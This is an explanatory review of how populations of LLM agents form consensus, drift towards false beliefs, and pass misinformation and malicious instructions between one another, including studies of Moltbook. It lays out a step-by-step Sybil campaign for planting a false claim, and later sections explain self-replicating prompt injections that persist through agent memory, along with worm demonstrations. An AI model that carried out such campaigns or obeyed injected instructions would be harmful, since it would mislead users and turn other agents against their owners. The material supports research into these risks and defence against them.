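The network connecting the agents rarely changes which word wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks where most could meet only a few others. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Sparse networks slowed agreement, in one case about twelvefold. The network matters more when a few committed agents try to overturn a convention.

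### Opinions that a model already favours

Between meaningless letters and matters of fact lie opinions on which a model leans one way. In a follow-up to the study with 1,000 agents, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They added the model's lean, h, to the earlier formula:

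P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Suppose β = 2, and only 10% of the agents support the option that the model favours, so m = −0.8. With a lean of h = 0.2, each agent picks the favoured option 8% of the time, and the population stays with the other option. With h = 0.5, each agent picks the favoured option 23% of the time, so support for it grows until it wins. A population can therefore get stuck on an opinion that its members would reject if they started from an even split.

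In simulations with 50 Gemma 3 27B agents, populations always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first. But for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the measured values of β and h implied that Gemma populations could get stuck on the less favoured side. The figure was about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. When the researchers started populations at 95% support for the less favoured side, the formula correctly distinguished the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

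The follow-up also calls this collective misalignment, but it compares the group's outcome with what the group would choose from an even start. Flint and colleagues compare the outcome with a single agent's first choice. Neither comparison shows whether the group's answer is right.

### DeGroot averaging

The standard model for beliefs that come in degrees is one that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. In it, each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs.

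Suppose three agents start out 90%, 20% and 10% sure of the false claim that the bridge opened in 1923. In each round, every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average, giving its own belief a weight of one half and each of the other two beliefs a weight of one quarter. After one round, the first agent's belief is ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.525.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Largest gap |
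|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.013 |

The agents converge on 0.4, the average of their starting beliefs. If some agents had more influence than others, the group would converge on a weighted average instead.

In DeGroot's model, therefore, the starting beliefs and the weights determine the belief the group settles on, and the network determines how fast it gets there. In the example, each round reduces the disagreement to a quarter of its previous size. In general, if each round multiplies the disagreement by a fraction λ, the disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln λ) rounds, or about every 6.6 rounds when λ = 0.9.

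Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed a topic such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds, and each could read only its neighbours' messages. The prompts assigned every agent a starting position (for, neutral or against) and usually specified how much weight it should give its own view. Another model scored how favourable the messages were.

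Disagreement shrank at close to the rate predicted from the network, and most groups ended near agreement. But when the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's model predicted the right category 32% of the time, no better than a guess. The topic mattered more than the starting positions. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin often turned against it, while groups that began mostly against veganism tended to come round to it.

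*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar result by comparing eight formulas for how agents' opinions change. Adding a pull towards a single opinion, which was shared by all the agents and depended on the model and topic, improved the formulas most. Neighbours still had some influence. The pull may partly reflect the prompts or how the researchers scored opinions, so it is not a pure measure of what the model believes.

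### Drift towards a false claim

Yazici and colleagues used debatable topics, so their results can't show whether agents drift towards the truth. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested factual claims, including common myths such as goldfish having a three-second memory. Its eight models had only 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and may not behave like today's leading models.

Dhayalkar placed a statement of confidence in an agent's chat history, such as 35%, showed the agent a peer's confidence, and measured its new confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each possible two-digit answer. After 73,080 such measurements, three assumptions behind DeGroot averaging had failed:

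- **Agents stay between the opinions they see.** An agent at 60% that hears 70% should end up somewhere between the two. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range. Many of these could reflect the model's tendency to change its answer even without a peer, but 4% to 38% of updates went outside the range against that tendency.
- **The average stays the same.** When two agents read each other's opinions, their average often moved.
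- **Only the connections matter.** The wording of the messages also changed the result. In simulated populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average final belief was 0.30 when agents spoke assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

The second failure can carry a whole population to a false belief. Let m(0) be the average belief at the start, and let each round raise it by a small amount b. After T rounds, the average is

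m(T) = min(1, m(0) + Tb)

Suppose a population's average belief in a false claim starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points each round. It reaches 25% after 10 rounds and 51% after 23. Reaching certainty takes (1 − 0.05) / 0.02 = 47.5 rounds, so the population saturates after 48. A population that started at 50% would saturate after 25. Under this formula, a lower starting belief delays the false consensus but can't prevent it.

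Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using each model's measured responses. The table shows the average drift when two agents read each other's opinions, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Population's final view of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believes them |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believes them |
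| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believes them in 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believes them in 88% of runs |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejects them |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejects them |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejects them |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejects them |

The two smallest models drifted upwards by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, which suggests they were simply agreeing. The other six drifted higher on true claims than on false ones, so their exchanges carried some information about the truth.

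The table also shows the limits of the drift formula. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B drifted slightly downwards on false claims on average, so the formula predicts that their populations would reject those claims, but most came to believe them. This is probably because b isn't constant. It can be negative at some levels of belief and positive at others, and a population may spend most of its time where b is positive. The simulations started from average beliefs of 30%, 50% or 70%, so they don't show whether a population that was 95% sure a claim was false would come to believe it.

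Small experiments with real agents gave similar results. Groups of 12 agents discussed four claims, two of them false, for eight rounds. Their average final belief in the false claims was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, but only 0.14 for Llama. Changing the network shifted final beliefs by at most 0.11 for any given model, while changing the model shifted them by up to 0.82.

Both Yazici and colleagues and Passaro and colleagues found that networks affect how fast agents converge, so the paper's title is too strong if it means that networks have no effect at all. The evidence better supports the claim that the network usually has little effect on where the agents end up.

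Drift can also lead agents to the correct answer. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which networked agents tended towards the scientifically accurate answer unless researchers gave them tendencies such as confirmation bias. But if the answer they settle on depends mainly on the model, even a correct consensus among thousands of copies adds little to a single copy's answer.

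### Populations that never agree

Some populations never settle on one answer. In the naming game, large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more". Flint and colleagues found that full agreement on either word was unstable, so a population that came close to it moved away.

Some populations settle into separate camps. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the naming game with ten letters on fixed networks, where each agent could play with only three neighbours. In networks with tightly knit clusters, different parts of the group tended to keep different letters. Longer memories made these groups settle faster, but into camps rather than one convention. In more evenly mixed networks, longer memories made settling slower.

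Agents can fail to agree even when instructed to. Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of agents to agree on a number from 0 to 50. With no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. If all agents had simply adopted the lowest starting number in their group, every group would have agreed after one exchange.

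Computer scientists have long known how to guarantee agreement even when some members are malicious, as long as more than two thirds of the group is honest. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that LLM agents working from prompts can fail to agree well within that limit. Just warning agents about possible sabotage can also make agreement less likely. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B groups with no saboteurs agreed in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention saboteurs and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some.

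These failures are surprising because the populations of 1,000 agreed without being asked to. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expected goals or rewards to make coordination easier. But differences between the tasks probably matter more than the goal. De Marzo's agents had two options and changed their minds one at a time, so each could see the current majority and join it. Berdoz's agents had 51 options and all moved at once, so two agents trying to accommodate each other could each switch to the other's number and still disagree. They also had to recognise that they had agreed and vote to stop.

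## What happens when a few agents do most of the talking?

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same chance to speak. In real groups, one agent may write half of the messages, or hundreds may follow the same popular account. How much this matters depends on whether the other agents change their opinions in response, which they may not do just because one agent talks a lot.

### Influence weights and effective voices

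In DeGroot's model, where agents repeatedly average their beliefs, the group's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' starting opinions. An agent's share of that average is its influence weight. The weights add up to 1, and each one depends on who listens to the agent:

influence of agent j = sum over all agents i of (influence of i × weight that i gives to j)

An agent can become very influential even if nobody listens to it much. Suppose a group has one well-known agent and 99 ordinary ones. In each round, every ordinary agent gives 3% of its weight to the well-known agent and keeps 97% for its own opinion. The well-known agent keeps 93% and spreads 7% evenly over the others. If its influence is h, then

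h = 0.93h + 0.03(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.3. The well-known agent has 30% of the influence, while each of the others has about 0.7%. If it is 90% sure that the bridge opened in 1923 and the others are 20% sure, the group settles on 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. With equal influence, the group would have settled on about 21%.

The number of effective voices is the number of equally influential members that the group amounts to:

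effective voices = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The squares come from how errors average out. If the agents' starting errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the group's error is a single agent's variance times the sum of the squared weights. For m equal voices, that sum is 1/m. In the example, it is 0.3² + 99 × 0.00707² = 0.095, so the 100 agents amount to 1/0.095, or about 10.5, effective voices. Adding more ordinary agents would hardly help, because the number can't exceed 1/0.3², or about 11, as long as one agent keeps 30% of the influence.

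In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson (2010) studied crowds whose members repeatedly average their opinions. They showed that if each agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, the final opinion of a growing crowd approaches the truth only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. This is because the number of effective voices lies between 1/w and 1/w², where w is the largest weight, so it can grow without limit only if w shrinks to zero. Even an honest and well-informed agent can therefore make a crowd less accurate if it keeps a fixed share of the influence, because the crowd never averages away that agent's errors.

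LLM agents don't average exactly, and their errors aren't independent, so the formulas are a benchmark for how much unequal influence could reduce a group's accuracy, not a prediction of what the agents will do.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) compares it to Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote while their creators watch.

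Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent takes part. Its owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook and verifies the account by email and with a post on X. The file contains instructions to return at regular intervals, download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. On each visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment on a post or write one, and then stops until the next visit. A timer therefore triggers much of the activity on Moltbook.

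Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026). The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. These are totals, so they don't show how busy the site is now.

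### Who talks and who gets attention

The most detailed data on participation come from the weeks before the sale. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps who had replied to whom by 2 February. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers Moltbook's first twelve days, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers the first two weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data for 40 days.

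Reciprocity in the table is the share of links between agents that go both ways. When agent A comments on agent B's post, the link counts as reciprocal if B also comments on one of A's posts.

| Study | Period (2026) | Sample | Inequality | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | 17,417 agents, 161,320 links | Top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions | Low |
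| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 15,083 accounts, 20,040 posts | Top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes | 1.0% |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 55,932 accounts, 226,938 posts | Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments analysed | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 posting accounts, 1.3 million posts | Top 1% of accounts received 43.5% of upvotes | 3.3% |

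Attention was much more unequal than posting. Price and colleagues measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for posts written, 0.926 for comments written and 0.992 for upvotes received.

The upvote figure is probably too high. One post in that dataset had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts had posted or commented. The highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger dataset was 7,858, which suggests that something had inflated the early totals. Upvotes in the early data are still very unequal without the top 1% of accounts, though the Gini coefficient falls to 0.786.

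Accounts that started posting early also got more upvotes. The first quarter of accounts to post had a median of 21, compared with 1 for the last quarter, although the later accounts had less time to collect them.

Few posts led to a conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because Moltbook's public interface didn't return every nested reply. Using a language model trained to recognise arguments, the researchers also found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases.

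Reciprocity was low partly because most accounts were active only briefly. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, so they had little chance to return a comment. An agent may also read without ever writing, which makes it harder to tell what a group has agreed on, as silent members did in Shao's replay of human discussions.

### Who is speaking?

An account on Moltbook may express an agent's own output or its owner's wishes. Li tried to tell the two apart by timing. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

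Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the method classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% undecided. The other accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

The 15.3% is probably a poor estimate of how many agents acted on their own, because a scheduled agent doesn't have to post on every visit. If it visits at fixed intervals and posts with probability q each time, the ratio is √(1 − q). An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71 and counts as undecided, even if no person steers it. To count as autonomous, it must post on more than three quarters of its visits.

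Automated accounts can also post at highly irregular times. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, 99 had irregular timing by their measure, but many acted several times a minute, in bursts too fast for a person to have typed. Regular timing can mislead too, since an owner can dictate what an agent says and still let it post on schedule.

Li's main check on the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours that followed a security breach and required owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts peaked at 47.9% in the days after the restart, and gives the contradictory explanation that scheduled agents came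 back before people did.

The method also supports the paper's best-known claim, that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li looked for the first account to post on each of six themes, including machine consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, but only four could be classified by timing. If 15.3% of accounts count as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. Most themes also became much rarer after the shutdown, which is better evidence that they depended on people, though the mix of active accounts changed at the same time.

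### One owner, many accounts

The number of owners matters as much as whether they steer their agents. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Many registered agents never posted, so the ratio among active agents may be quite different.

Suppose 100 accounts have equal influence, so they look like 100 effective voices. If one person controls 30 of them, those 30 are one voice with 30% of the influence, and the group has 1 / (0.3² + 70 × 0.01²), or about 10.3, effective voices. This is almost the same as when a single agent had 30% of the influence, but it is harder to notice because every account has the same influence.

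Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. An operator who wanted agents to believe that the bridge opened in 1923 could proceed as follows:

1. Register many accounts and give each a different personality.
2. Have one of them post the claim.
3. Have the others confirm it in different words and upvote it within minutes, before most agents have seen the post.
4. Wait for unconnected agents to repeat the claim, so that some of the support comes from accounts the operator doesn't control.

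By the last step, even an investigator who removed all the operator's accounts would still find agents that agreed with the claim.

Four accounts on Moltbook show signs of coordination. They wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four, but also reports that their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. Li collected only about 12% of the site's comments, so the four accounts' share of all comments may not be 32%.

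Price and colleagues found another suspicious group among the 100 best-connected accounts. Its 14 members all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano and posted in the same few communities. Many had similar names, such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. An agent that read their posts might count 14 supporters where there was only one campaign, though the researchers did not establish who ran the accounts.

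### Attention without lasting influence

This doesn't show that the busiest accounts changed what other agents thought. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such effects in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. Two of the four accounts Li had identified wrote about 18% of these comments. The account that received the most comments got only 4,462, or about 0.2%.

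They measured influence with PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. An account scores highly if it receives comments from other high-scoring accounts. This is nearly the same rule as for influence weights, with comments in place of trust. The top accounts changed from day to day, and the top ten's share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days.

Price and colleagues calculated PageRank over the whole twelve days, and the top account had 0.57% of the total. If comments did measure influence, the network would have had at least 1/0.0057, or about 175, effective voices. This minimum is far below the network's 14,067 accounts, but no single account came close to dominating the network. The calculation treats every account as a separate voice, so the number would be lower if some owners ran several accounts.

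Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with one another. The lack of comments is weak evidence that agents have no shared view about whom to listen to, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 60% of all posts on Moltbook received no comments. But the few answers show no sign of such a view.

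Agents also seemed to learn little from one another. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts did not become more similar to that post, and agents did not start writing more of the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes. These tests compare the general content of posts, so they could miss an agent that changed its mind about a single fact. Still, they suggest that an account could write a large share of Moltbook's comments and have almost no influence.

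### How many stubborn agents can overturn a convention?

Influence is easier to measure when agents have to coordinate. In the naming game, where pairs of agents try to choose the same word, a committed group that always chooses the same alternative word can eventually convert everyone else. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents needed to do this. It was about 25% in experiments with people. In earlier experiments with LLM agents, where any two agents could be paired, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

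Passaro and colleagues tested whether the position of the committed agents in a network matters. Their 10,000 simulated agents, which copied the measured behaviour of four models, began in full agreement on one word. The researchers then made some agents always choose the other word and looked for the smallest share of these agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs.

One network had a few hubs with up to 100 contacts each, while most agents had fewer than ten. In the other, nearly every agent had four or five. The table shows the median critical mass across models and word pairs.

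| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most contacts | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with hubs, about 260 committed agents were enough when placed in the best-connected positions, compared with 1,600 in random positions and nearly 3,500 in the least connected ones.

The three numbers reflect how often agents play. The simulation picks a random connection for each game, so an agent with 50 contacts plays ten times as often as one with five. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 54.8 contacts on average, compared with 8.64 for the whole population, so they fill 2.5% × 54.8 / 8.64, or about 16%, of the places in all games. A random 16% of agents also fill 16% of the places. The least connected 35% have just over four contacts each and fill about 17%. The committed agents' share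 of the conversations therefore seems to be what matters, and hubs are powerful because they take part in so many.

Results varied widely around the medians. Some Llama conventions collapsed when 32 or fewer of the 10,000 agents opposed them, and a few changed with no opposition. At the other extreme, 27 of the tested combinations required at least 95% of the population to be committed. An estimate for one model and convention is therefore weak evidence about another.

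Limiting each agent's contacts can also make a population easier to convert, even when the committed agents are placed at random. For the less popular of two Phi-4 conventions, the median critical mass was 26.2% when all agents could meet and 10.2% when each had only four contacts. The pattern reversed for Llama's more popular conventions, so it isn't a general rule.

### Stronger models have more influence

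Agents can differ in influence even if they all talk equally often. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, in populations of 24 agents, eight per model. Each model had its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory held 20 labels, which at the start were all its model's own. In each step, a random agent said a label, and another random agent replaced the oldest label in its memory with that one.

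If the models had been equally influential, each label would have won a third of the time. In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of runs. In mixes of three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, much closer to an equal split.

The stronger models also adopted other labels, but they repeated the most common label in their memory more consistently, so their own label kept its lead for longer. Weaker models followed their memory more loosely and gave up their labels sooner. Minegishi and colleagues suspect this is because larger models are better at picking up patterns in their prompt, but they did not test the cause directly.

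All the labels were meaningless, so the strongest model's label was no better than the others. When a group mixes one strong model with several cheaper ones, the models may therefore agree only because the cheaper ones have adopted the strong model's answer.

### Why the network matters for conventions but hardly for drift

Hubs are powerful here, whereas Dhayalkar found that the network had little effect on which beliefs agents drifted towards. The two experiments differ in what sustains an agent's opinion.

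A convention sustains itself because, when nearly everyone uses one word, each agent has a good reason to keep using it. The same would be true of the other word. To change the convention, a committed group has to get enough agents to switch that the other word becomes the safer choice, and the group's position in the network determines how much influence it has. In Dhayalkar's simulations, an opinion persisted mostly because the model itself was biased towards it.

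Dhayalkar's populations also contained no agents that refused to change their minds. When Passaro and colleagues left out such committed agents, the network rarely changed the winning word either, so the two sets of results agree where they are most comparable. Neither shows what would happen if committed agents at the hubs kept repeating a false factual claim. DeGroot's model predicts that even one such agent would eventually bring all the others to its view. In the earlier example, if the well-known agent listened to nobody, its influence would rise from 30% to 100%. Real agents might resist if their language model favours the truth strongly enough.

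The network also matters when agents decide whether to pass something on. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents in several networks, all running on a small Mistral model. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. Sharing was permanent, so a post could reach a tipping point and spread to most of the network. Depending on the post, this took a starting group of 6% to 15% of agents on a network with hubs, and 6% to 21% on a more even network with five contacts per agent.

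Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the proportion of them that had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Well-connected agents were therefore easier to persuade when the same proportion of their contacts had shared a post, and they could also spread it to more agents.

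Passaro and colleagues' simulation leaves out this effect, because their agents respond only to their last five games and never learn how many contacts they have. On a platform that shows agents how many others support a claim, hubs could be easier to win over than they are in the naming game.

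## How do false claims and malicious instructions spread from agent to agent?

A false claim changes what the next agent believes, while a malicious instruction changes what it does. A false claim can spread without anyone intending it, because agents repeat what they believe during ordinary work. A malicious instruction spreads only if the agents that read it obey it and pass it on.

### How a claim loses its source

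Suppose the wrong date for the bridge comes from a single misreading:

1. Agent A reads a blurred scan and tells agent B that the bridge "may have opened in 1923".
2. Agent B saves a summary to its memory: "The bridge opened in 1923." The doubt and the source are both gone.
3. Agent B later uses that note to write a web page about the town.
4. Agent C finds the page in a search and repeats the date to agent A.
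5. Agent A takes this as independent confirmation of what it read.

The claim now seems to have a web page and three agents behind it, but all of them rest on one blurred scan.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built six-agent networks in which this loop can form. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had no instructions to favour it. Each of the 540 claims placed an invented thing in a category, in fields from commerce to mathematics.

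In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbours' latest messages and its own memory, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or stayed uncertain. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any other agent that had accepted the claim.

The table shows how often the five ordinary agents accepted the claims, averaged over three networks.

| Model | Asked alone (%) | After ten rounds (%) |
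|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 94.5 |

In nearly every case, either all the agents in a group accepted a claim or none did. When all agents could message one another, Opus 5 agents accepted claims 47.2% of the time, and all five agents in a group accepted 45.6% of the claims. About 97% of acceptances came from unanimous groups, so a user looking for a dissenting agent would seldom have found one.

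The two columns differ in the documents available to the agents as well as in the presence of peers. An agent asked alone had no documents, while an agent in the network could find articles that supported the claim but no background page that mentioned the invented thing. Accepting a plausible claim under those conditions is not unreasonable. Accepting claims that the researchers classed as impossible is harder to excuse, and the four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of those, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible ones.

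When the fabricator was removed halfway through, acceptance among Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds, because the articles and the agents' memories were still there. Yu and colleagues point to a similar case outside the laboratory, in which paid services filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband and several AI assistants then recommended it.

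### False memories

Many people wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Shared false memories like this are called the Mandela effect. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would adopt a false memory from its peers.

Thirteen models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, then again after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. In the short-term test, the model answered immediately. In the long-term test, it first summarized the conversation, then answered in a new session using only the summary. The table shows the percentage of originally right answers that became wrong.

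| Model | Immediately | From its summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 85.1 |

Summarising weakened the false answer for 12 of the 13 models, though often only slightly. It strengthened the false answer for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the summary kept the group's conclusion but dropped the reasons to doubt it.

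In another version, the peers had coordinated roles. One introduced the error, others added details, agreed or posed as an expert, and one expressed doubt before giving in. In the short-term test, the coordinated group misled nine of the 13 models more often than an ordinary group did. The long-term figures for this version are inconsistent. GPT-5 was initially wrong on 17.6% of the questions and reportedly lost only 1.7% of its right answers, so its error rate should be at most about 19%, but the reported rate is 39.3%.

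The influence of coordinated groups peaked at six agents. With nine or more, the agent under test made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent treated such a polished performance as suspect. The influence of ordinary groups levelled off at about seven agents and did not reverse.

### Errors in working teams

Teams of agents that write software or analyse data also build on one another's output. *From Spark to Fire* tested six popular frameworks for connecting such agents. The researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and tracked which agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The test shows how rarely the other agents stop an error. It doesn't show how easily a team picks one up, because the first agent had good reason to trust its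 own instructions.

In teams where a manager hands out work, an error that began with the manager reached every agent. An error that began with a worker could spread only if the manager adopted it, so it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted false claims through ordinary messages, as an outside attacker could. A claim stated on its own seldom corrupted the finished work. When the message presented the same claim as company policy, it corrupted the work in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth.

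The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct the longer they last. But it measures this by counting the contaminated output produced before the correction, which would grow with any delay even if errors got no harder to correct. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they found that acceptance of the false claims persisted after the fabricator left.

An adversary in a debate can argue for a claim as well as state it. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent with confident, coherent and misleading arguments lowered a group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, and retrieving documents could make matters worse by making flawed arguments look better supported. Speaking order can also matter. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based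 multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a misleading adviser tried to spoil a leader's calculations, and whichever agent spoke first had an advantage.

*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade, but become much more persuasive when others can read that reasoning. A team of such models could therefore resist weak arguments from outside and still be misled by one of its own members.

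Agents can influence each other without making a claim. *Thought Virus* describes agents that pick up a bias from text with no apparent connection to it, so a filter that looks for false statements would miss it. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear.

### How content becomes an order

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the content it works on as one sequence of text. Developers mark the two parts and train models to treat them differently, but nothing in the model strictly separates them. An agent summarising a web page that contains a command may therefore carry out the command. A prompt injection is text that someone puts in such content to make an agent treat it as an instruction.

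The risk is greater on Moltbook, where agents routinely follow a checklist from the site. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that they do this every 30 minutes by default. An agent that regularly follows instructions from a website has less reason to treat a malicious one as suspicious.

A self-replicating instruction also makes the agent pass the same instruction on. Many agents start each session with an empty context, so the instruction usually has to survive in a file or memory as well:

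1. The agent reads the instruction in a message or post.
2. It saves the instruction where it will read it again, such as in its memory file.
3. In a later session, it reads the file and sends the instruction to other agents.
4. Those agents do the same.

In 2024, researchers demonstrated several attacks that spread from agent to agent. Morris II, named after an internet worm from 1988, targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when writing replies. Agent Smith used a doctored image that agents kept in memory and showed to one another. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated Prompt Infection, in which a compromised agent copies the malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such attacks last longest when they reach an agent's memory.

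When the system itself stores and forwards text word for word, an attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, in which agents spread an idea because they have taken it up. To find effective starting prompts, they ran an automated search in which one model repeatedly rewrote the prompts and the versions that spread best went on to the next round.

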